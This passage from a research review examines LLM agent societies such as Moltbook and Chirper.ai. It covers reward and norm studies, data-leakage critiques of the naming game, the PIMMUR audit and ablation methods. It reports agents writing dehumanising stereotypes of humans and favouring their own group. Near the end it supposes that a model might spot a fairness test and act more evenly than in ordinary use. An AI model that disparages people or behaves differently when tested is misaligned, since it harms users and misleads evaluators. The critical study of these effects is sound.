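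Token posts are another likely cause of the apparent change in content. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts that "minted" units of a digital token called mbc-20. Each contained a short piece of code, and together they made up 96% of that day's posts. Over the whole month, token posts made up 57.2% of the total. An agent that had a popular post in early February and then began minting would have posted more, and its posts would have been less like its profile, even if votes had no effect on it. Feng and colleagues do not describe removing token posts from the reward tests. Similarity to profiles was also falling in general, from 0.509 on agents' first day to 0.476 by their seventh.

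Hostile posts are strongly associated with hostile comments, but a divisive subject could provoke both. Feng and colleagues also observe that most hostile comments received no reply, and infer that agents avoid conflict. This is weak evidence, because few comments on Moltbook receive any reply.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict on votes mostly because *MoltNet* lacks a control. Both teams looked for a change after a success, but only Li's team checked how much change would appear if the votes had gone to different posts. Running this shuffled test on *MoltNet*'s longer data, without the token posts, would show whether the additional three weeks matter.

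The teams measured different things when they studied norms. Feng's team grouped the posts in each community by similarity and gave a language model the ten most central posts in each group. The model judged that 47% of the groups followed a clear format. Because this is a snapshot, it doesn't show that any agent moved towards the format, and one busy account repeating a template could also have produced such a group. The researchers tested the model on the token posts, whose format software can recognise exactly, and it identified them almost perfectly. But agents use that format because the token system requires it, whether or not a community approves.

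Li's data ended the day before the flood of token posts, and the team removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times. Li's study therefore left out much of the most uniform writing in *MoltNet*'s data.

The agents' memory may limit what both studies can show. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having memory, but Li, Han and colleagues describe them as lacking any apparent memory of their own past. If an agent's software saves nothing between visits, the agent cannot use what it learned on an earlier visit, however sociable the site is. Recording what each agent had stored could help distinguish agents that ignored one another from agents that could not remember.

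### Complaints about spam and risky advice

A norm in the fuller sense involves reproach, and agents did complain about the token posts. Feng and colleagues searched 160 communities that had nothing to do with tokens and found 886 posts discussing the minting. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is a format for structured data). Among the communities that discussed the minting, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received token posts and in 30 of the 60 that had not.

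These posts show disapproval, but nobody tested whether they reduced the spam. They are also rare in a collection of a million posts.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examines replies to posts that might lead other agents to act. Manik and Wang classified 18.4% of 39,026 posts as "action-inducing" and found that these drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts. Insults were rare in replies to both kinds of post.

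The study classified posts and replies by keyword. A post counted as action-inducing if it contained at least one word or phrase from a list that included "do", "use", "should" and "how to", so a post asking "what should I call my cat?" would qualify. Longer posts are more likely to contain such a word by accident. Replies counted as cautionary if they used terms such as "unsafe" or "risky", which may also appear in ordinary discussions of computer security. The study did not record whether any agent followed the advice or heeded a warning.

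Even genuine warnings may not be a norm that arose on Moltbook. Developers train chatbots to warn people about dangerous instructions, and agents may bring that habit to the site. Researchers could test this by showing the same posts to the same models outside Moltbook and counting how many warnings they give.

### Communities can change when their members do not

Li, Han and colleagues followed 42 communities for 18 weeks, using an archive of 3.1 million posts. Posts became significantly more alike within 12 communities and less alike within eight. The vocabularies of different communities also became less similar, with the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs rising from 0.39 to 0.52. Some of this rise could come from smaller weekly samples as activity declined, since small samples of words differ more by chance.

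The researchers conclude that communities changed mainly through agents joining and leaving. If agents had been learning local ways of writing, those that stayed longest should have converged most. But among agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks, similarity did not rise significantly in any of the communities that had become more alike overall.

In a hypothetical forum, five agents write about finance and five write poems. Posts on the same subject have a similarity of 0.6, and posts on different subjects have a similarity of 0.2. The average across all 45 pairs of agents is 0.38. If the poets leave, the average rises to 0.6, although no agent has changed how it writes.

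There is some direct evidence of this sorting. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the community they joined and 0.34 to another chosen at random. Agents whose posts were closer to their community's centre stayed active about two days longer than the rest (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40).

Newcomers' first posts may also fit a forum because the agents read it before posting and imitate what they read. Such imitation would count as socialisation only if it lasted, but it would mean that agents respond to one another more than the sorting account suggests.

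Communities can become less alike over time and still be similar. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that Moltbook's communities differed less from one another in content than Reddit's did, and that posts within a community were usually less varied.

Individual agents do become more repetitive over time. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly five months of data, focusing on 30,076 agents that posted regularly. The researchers measured the average distance between an agent's own posts and comments within a week, where a lower distance means more repetition. The average was 0.49 for agents, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users, and the agents' figure fell by 0.013 a week over the first four weeks. The researchers found the same decline when they compared older and newer agents in the same week, so a site-wide trend cannot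 explain it.

Li, Li and Zhou's drift test could not have detected this narrowing, because an agent's range can narrow without its centre moving. The narrowing also does not show that agents influence one another, because an agent that rereads its own posts could narrow its range without influence from others, much as early topics reinforce themselves in simulated towns. Growing similarity between agents is better evidence of mutual influence, but it happened much more slowly. The distance from an agent's posts to the most similar posts by other agents fell by only 0.0024 a week, from an average of about 0.32. In the comparison of older and newer agents, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

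Owners also change their agents. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents, and 50 had altered their agent's setup, two-thirds of them at least weekly. One interviewed owner noticed that his agent was "always responding to the same stuff" and widened its subject from food prices to finance. Without the owner's records, a researcher could mistake an edit like this for the influence of other agents.

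Researchers have also looked for shared habits in word meanings. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, note that more than 521 agents in over 80 communities used the word "crustafarian", meaning a follower of the site's invented religion. They trained separate word embeddings on each of eight weeks of posts and measured how far words moved from one week to the next. The average was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit, so the contexts in which words appeared were much less stable among the agents. Sorting could contribute to this too, since a word's usual contexts change when different agents start using it.

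Lin and colleagues argue that the cause is the agents' lack of lasting memory, not the site's youth. As evidence, they compare how strongly the size of one week's movement correlates with the size of the next. The correlation was about 0.17 on Moltbook, where it wasn't statistically significant, and 0.31 on Reddit. A Reddit community in its first eight weeks had a statistically significant correlation, but it was only 0.08. This is lower than Moltbook's, so the comparison doesn't rule out youth as the explanation.

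### Chirper.ai, an earlier network

Chirper.ai, a social network for agents that resembles X, preceded Moltbook. It opened in April 2023 and soon had over 45,000 accounts running on ChatGPT, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). A person writes a short description of each agent, and the platform runs the agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) explains that each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions and repeatedly chooses from a menu that includes posting, searching, liking, replying and following.

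In this arrangement, the agents act without their creators' intervention, so an owner's edits are a less likely cause of change than on Moltbook. The dataset also includes 4,805 agents with no initial description, which lets researchers estimate how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its persona.

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) tracked agents' posts and the accounts they followed on Chirper.ai over time. Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar others. The agents' initial descriptions gave them a gender, but they did not consistently write in the way people conventionally associate with that gender. A persona therefore doesn't permanently fix an agent's behaviour, though some of the variation may come from the platform's use of several models during the study. The study also concerns how agents express gender, not what they believe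 about men and women.

### Stereotypes about humans

One study has directly measured stereotypes on Moltbook, specifically those about humans in general. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched more than a million posts for general claims about humans, such as "Humans crave attention," and found 17,343 candidate sentences in about 1.4% of posts. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each sentence was a stereotype, which quality it concerned and whether it was favourable. Unlike those of the judge in Guo and Xu's office, its judgements were checked against those of human annotators. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of three annotators on whether a sentence was a stereotype for 90% of items, and on which quality it concerned for 76%.

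About half of the roughly 10,900 stereotypes were mainly descriptive. The other 5,248 passed judgement on one of four qualities:

| Quality | Share of all judgements | Negative, within that quality | Positive, within that quality | Neutral, within that quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Autonomy | 13.2% | 62% | 11% | 27% |
| Morality | 9.2% | 76% | 20% | 4% |
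| Friendliness | 9.1% | 49% | 32% | 19% |

73% of these judgements were negative. The typical complaint was that humans are slow, forgetful or unable to understand what agents do. The ten most prolific authors wrote only 14% of the stereotypes, so a few hostile accounts cannot explain the pattern.

The agents may well have held this view before they joined Moltbook. Stories and essays that contrast quick machines with slow humans are common, and models were probably trained on many of them. Xu and colleagues did not ask the same models about humans outside Moltbook, so the study has no baseline. They did track the negative share over time, and it stayed at around 40–46%, apparently with the descriptive sentences included, which gives no sign that using the site made agents more negative.

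To see whether hostile language spreads, the researchers looked at 36 posts that used dehumanising words such as "meatbags" and had received comments. Commenters repeated the language under 11 of the posts, and five of those commenters had not used it before. But it is normal for a reply to repeat words from the post it answers, so this does not show a lasting effect. The researchers did not check whether the five went on to use the language elsewhere.

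Xu and colleagues also tested whether communities favour their regular members. For each post, they calculated how much of the author's earlier activity was in that community. Posts by relative outsiders received more comments, but they were longer. When they compared each author's posts with the author's own average, familiarity with the community made no consistent difference. Agents on Moltbook therefore show little sign of rejecting outsiders, at least in how much feedback they give.

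Nobody appears to have measured whether agents on Moltbook or Chirper.ai hold stereotypes about agents that run on particular models, or about groups of people such as women or the elderly. Xu and colleagues say they made neither kind of comparison. There is also no evidence on whether agents apply their view of humans to individuals, which would make it a stereotype in practice as well as in words. To test for stereotypes about models, a researcher could publish identical posts from accounts whose profiles name different models, then compare the votes and replies. Some accounts would have to name no model, as a baseline for telling whether agents were favouring one label or penalising another.

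## Are these effects produced by interaction or recalled from training text?

Agents on Moltbook may have learned the idea that humans are slow and forgetful from training text rather than from one another. A similar doubt applies to the laboratory games, because the models' training text probably describes those games too. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes this objection to the naming game, in which groups of agents agree on a word without a leader or a vote.

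Data leakage means that a model's training data already contained the answers to a test. If a model can identify the game and has learned from its training data how such games usually end, it may reproduce the known result. Its choices could look the same as those of an agent that reached a convention through experience, so researchers could not tell the two apart from the choices alone.

### Asking the models what they are playing

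Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game. They asked each model ten times whether the set-up resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would settle on one option.

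These answers show that the models had relevant knowledge, but not that they used it while playing. The question prompted them to look for a theory, whereas the game's prompt requires only a move. The 14 models also did not include Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, two of the four models in the original experiment.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, since a model could still recognise its structure. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would have to invent one that captured something interesting about human behaviour.

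Their other objection is that the software itself produced part of the result. After a match, it cut an agent's list of words down to the one that had just succeeded, which made the agent's next choice trivial.

### What the reply answers

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that the word-list rule in their experiment is a standard part of the naming game and treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why a group prefers M to Q. The rule also does not seem to have forced the agents' choices, since Llama 3.1 agents occasionally changed their letter after a match.

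To test for leakage from training data, the researchers asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" every time. Most research on the naming game concerns populations, so the researchers infer that the models were not drawing on it.

The models had also advised players to stick with the first word that succeeded. In a group, this would prevent agreement. If half the agents first succeed with Q and the other half with M, and no agent switches, every meeting between the two halves will fail.

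Switching after each failure would not be enough either. When an agent that said Q and a partner that said M both switch, the group still has as many of each letter as before. Agreement must therefore have depended on how agents responded to longer histories. But a weaker form of the objection still holds, because agents could have learned from training text to pick the option they have seen most often, and that rule helps a group to agree.

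Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a group following a script would have ignored the committed agents, which instead overturned established conventions. This result shows that agents respond to what happens during the game. It is weaker evidence against leakage from training text, because an agent that had learned from that text to match its partners would also switch once enough of them had changed.

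The collective bias is much harder to explain as recall. No published account of the naming game predicts that groups will settle on M rather than Q, or that Llama 3.1 groups will abandon Q after everyone has agreed on it. The bias also varied between models that were probably trained on much of the same research. The reply's description of the bias as non-deterministic is too strong, since all 40 Llama 3 groups chose M. The models' way of breaking ties does come from training, but learning a tie-breaking habit is different from recalling an experiment's result.

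The researchers accept that leakage could spoil other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. When the researchers tried this game informally in early 2024, most models attributed their choices to the published literature. For their own experiment, the researchers chose a game with interchangeable answers, partly because a model could not learn from the literature which answer would win.

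Barrie and Törnberg are therefore right that agreement alone cannot show that models would develop conventions if they had never read about them. The reply makes a good case that interaction determined which convention the agents adopted. The two sides use "emergent" differently. For Flint Ashery and colleagues, a convention is emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority, which can happen even among agents that have read game theory. Barrie and Törnberg want evidence that models organise themselves as human populations do. They acknowledge that people also learn from research, and that economics students are more likely than others to reach the predicted outcome in coordination games.

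### Six conditions for a believable simulation

The criticism extends well beyond one game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out six conditions for studies that use agent societies to draw conclusions about human behaviour. In a version from September 2026, the researchers checked 576 studies from 350 papers.

| Condition | Example of a breach | Studies that met it |
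|---|---|---|
| *Profile*: agents differ from one another | Agents differ only in their names and numbers of friends | 85.4% |
| *Interaction*: agents respond to one another | A single agent reads that ten peers have chosen A | 92.6% |
| *Memory*: agents keep and update what they learn | Agents rephrase a rumour and pass it on without storing anything | 83.5% |
| *Minimal control*: the prompt does not dictate the result | The prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
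| *Unawareness*: agents cannot tell what the experiment is testing | A list of friends and enemies gives away the theory | 37.7% |
| *Realism*: claims about people rest on human data | Researchers compare the agents only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

At least one condition failed in 91.1% of the studies, close to the 89.7% in an earlier pilot of 39 papers. Only 14 studies (2.4%) clearly met all six, and the remaining 6.5% or so did not report enough to judge. Meeting all six is a strict standard, because if the conditions were independent, the rates in the table would leave only about 4% of studies passing.

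To test for unawareness, Zhou and colleagues gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. Older models in the pilot did so in 50.8%, and the researchers take the increase as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. But the pilot covered different papers, and the newer models may have been trained on the published simulations. A correct answer from a 2026 model also doesn't show that the model used in a 2023 experiment recognised the experiment.

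Whether a model recognises an experiment depends heavily on the study's design. Only 17.3% of studies based on strategic games met the unawareness condition, compared with 87.5% of the few open-ended agent societies. Leakage from training text is therefore a greater concern for the naming game or Tajfel's task than for a simulated town.

The test for minimal control is less reliable. The six models flagged about half of the prompts as steering agents towards a result, but on a sample of 33 simulations their judgments agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. The models often flagged ordinary personality descriptions that the reviewers considered necessary.

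### Which effects survived?

Zhou and colleagues also repeated five published experiments after correcting some of these faults.

| Published effect | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents come to believe fake news | Removed the instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Groups of three form "balanced" friendships and rivalries | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
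| A message keeps its meaning as agents pass it on | Removed the instruction to be accurate | Meaning drifted faster |
| Agents follow the majority | A discussion replaced a count of votes | The effect shrank, and vanished in some set-ups |
| A few agents attract most of the friends | Conversation replaced information about popularity | The pattern survived |

According to the paper's abstract, such effects "often vanish or reverse", but most of the effects in the five experiments only shrank. The experiments also cannot show how many published effects would survive, because the researchers chose papers that had released their code and that also broke at least one condition. Some of the changes did more than remove a fault. For example, opinions are harder to read in a discussion than in a vote count, which could weaken the majority's influence even if no model had recognised the original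 experiment.

The second experiment provides the clearest sign of recall. The psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory predicts patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning as they made their choices, which is better evidence than asking a model afterwards. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, an agent with two friends who were enemies usually stayed friends with both, contrary to the theory.

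The size of that effect is hard to judge without a chance baseline. If each of the three pairs is equally likely to be friends or enemies, five of the eight possible patterns count as balanced, or 62.5%. By that standard, the original result was no better than chance. If two agents can disagree about whether they are friends, and balance requires them to agree, the baseline is only five in 64, or about 8%. This rough calculation is not from the paper, but it shows how much the baseline depends on the way the researchers recorded relationships.

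The message experiment also does not show that agents with no instruction about accuracy distort messages as much as agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. The estimated difference between these two groups was larger than the one between the original agents and those with no instruction. It was not significant because the estimate was less precise.

### Removing the supposed cause

An ablation tests an explanation more directly, by removing the supposed cause of an effect to see whether the effect disappears. *Behavior Is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that claims of emergence need tests of this kind, according to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. Project Sid ran an ablation that removed the module that tracked other agents.

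Behaviour alone can mislead because a system may produce the expected result for some other reason. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) warns that a system can pass every check on its results even if none of its advertised mechanisms affects what it does. It also cites an audit in which none of four claims of emergence held up against a random baseline.

Anagnou and Salge propose testing norms with an ablation that removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another. If the shared behaviour then disappears, the group was actively maintaining it. If it persists, the agents may have absorbed it earlier in the run, the environment may produce it, or it may come from the models' training.

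A researcher could test this in the naming game by replacing the partner's choices in each agent's memory with random letters. The agents would still know the rules and could recognise the game, but they could no longer respond to one another. If groups still agreed on M, the preference would have to come from the model or the prompt. If they no longer agreed, that would show that agreement requires interaction.

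Even that result would not refute Barrie and Törnberg, because an agent following a remembered strategy also needs to see what its partners choose. To test their explanation, researchers would have to remove the knowledge instead. Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training text should contain nothing about experiments devised after about 1950. That would exclude both Tajfel's experiments and the naming game. These models are small, though, so they might fail to agree only because they could not follow the rules.

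Chen's scripted histories are a less direct test of whether favouritism is recalled from training text. An agent repeating Tajfel's results would favour its own group, but Chen's agents favoured the other group after seeing members of their own group do so. They could still have been using general knowledge about copying others or returning favours.

An ablation changes the prompt, and even changes that should not matter can have large effects. Ferrara (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that small changes to the format of personas or the framing of a game could shift cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The change that caused the largest shift in one model shifted another by only 1 point. Researchers should therefore compare an ablation with a rewording that preserves the prompt's meaning. Zhou and colleagues did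 so in the fake-news experiment. Removing the instruction from the reworded prompt still reduced belief by 16 points, compared with 23 for the original wording.

### Agents that are too agreeable

Training can distort a simulation even when the models do not recognise an experiment. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chatroom conversations among agents running on eight models with conversations between people. The agents were generally more positive, expressed less disagreement and repeated one another more. Topics from the first few messages also influenced the rest of the conversation more than they did among people.

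In tests of one small Llama model with groups of up to 32 participants, conversations became more positive as groups grew beyond five, perhaps because participants replied to polite messages with more politeness.

When models invented the participants, they also gave them unusually prestigious jobs. Professionals made up 27% to 62% of the roles, depending on the model, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. Farm work and other elementary jobs account for 40% of real workers but at most 6% of the invented roles. A simulated town with this population would contain few people to whom stereotypes about low-status jobs could apply.

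Bian and colleagues attribute the cheerful tone partly to training chatbots on people's preferences. In two preference datasets, the answers people preferred were more positive than those they rejected. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test it by training models with and without these preferences. The two reasoning models were less positive than the others, and one of them, o3, matched the tone of one of the two sets of human conversations.

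Those conversations were between pairs of paid strangers with little to argue about, so a comparison with real disputes might show a larger gap. Little open hostility between groups in a simulation may therefore reflect the models' politeness more than an absence of bias. Lee's agents, for instance, showed favouritism through compliments rather than criticism.

### Resembling people and predicting deployed agents

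Whether this agreeableness makes a simulation misleading depends on what the simulation is for. Agents that never panic or quarrel are a poor guide for a health ministry that wants to know how a town will react to an epidemic. But if a company wants to know how its own agents will behave in a shared project, their agreeableness is part of what it needs to measure.

Recall from training is a bigger problem for the ministry, which needs agents that resemble people, than for the company, which needs a test that predicts how its agents will behave in use. If agents favoured their own group because the model was trained on accounts of Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys, their behaviour would match the human results but add no independent evidence about people.

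*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* also reports that agent societies reproduce how human interactions begin but not how they develop. When a well-known experiment suggested one choice and the actual payoffs suggested another, most models' choices followed no consistent rule based on the situation. The paper concludes that such societies can support only exploratory claims.

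The source of a bias matters less to a company using the agents. If agents that divide computing time between two teams favour their own team, the other team loses that time whether the habit came from training text or from earlier rounds. Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves. Their finding that 91.1% of studies break a condition therefore doesn't undermine the collective bias found in the naming game, as long as it is treated as a result about language models.

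Recall can still make a laboratory result a poor guide to how deployed agents behave. Instructions about points, players and two arbitrary groups may prompt recall of Tajfel's experiment, while a request to arrange hospital shifts probably will not. Favouritism that depends on this recall might then disappear in ordinary work. A laboratory test could also understate favouritism, if a model detects a test of fairness and treats people more evenly than it otherwise would.

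A company could test its agents for favouritism by giving them the same choice twice, once as a points game and once as a routine task with their usual tools, memory and contacts. Favouritism that appeared only in the game would be weak evidence that they show it at work. If it appeared in both, the company would still want to know the cause, because the fix depends on it. Removing a sentence from the prompt might be enough if that sentence produced the bias, but if the bias grew through the agents' responses to one another, the company might have to change which messages they see.
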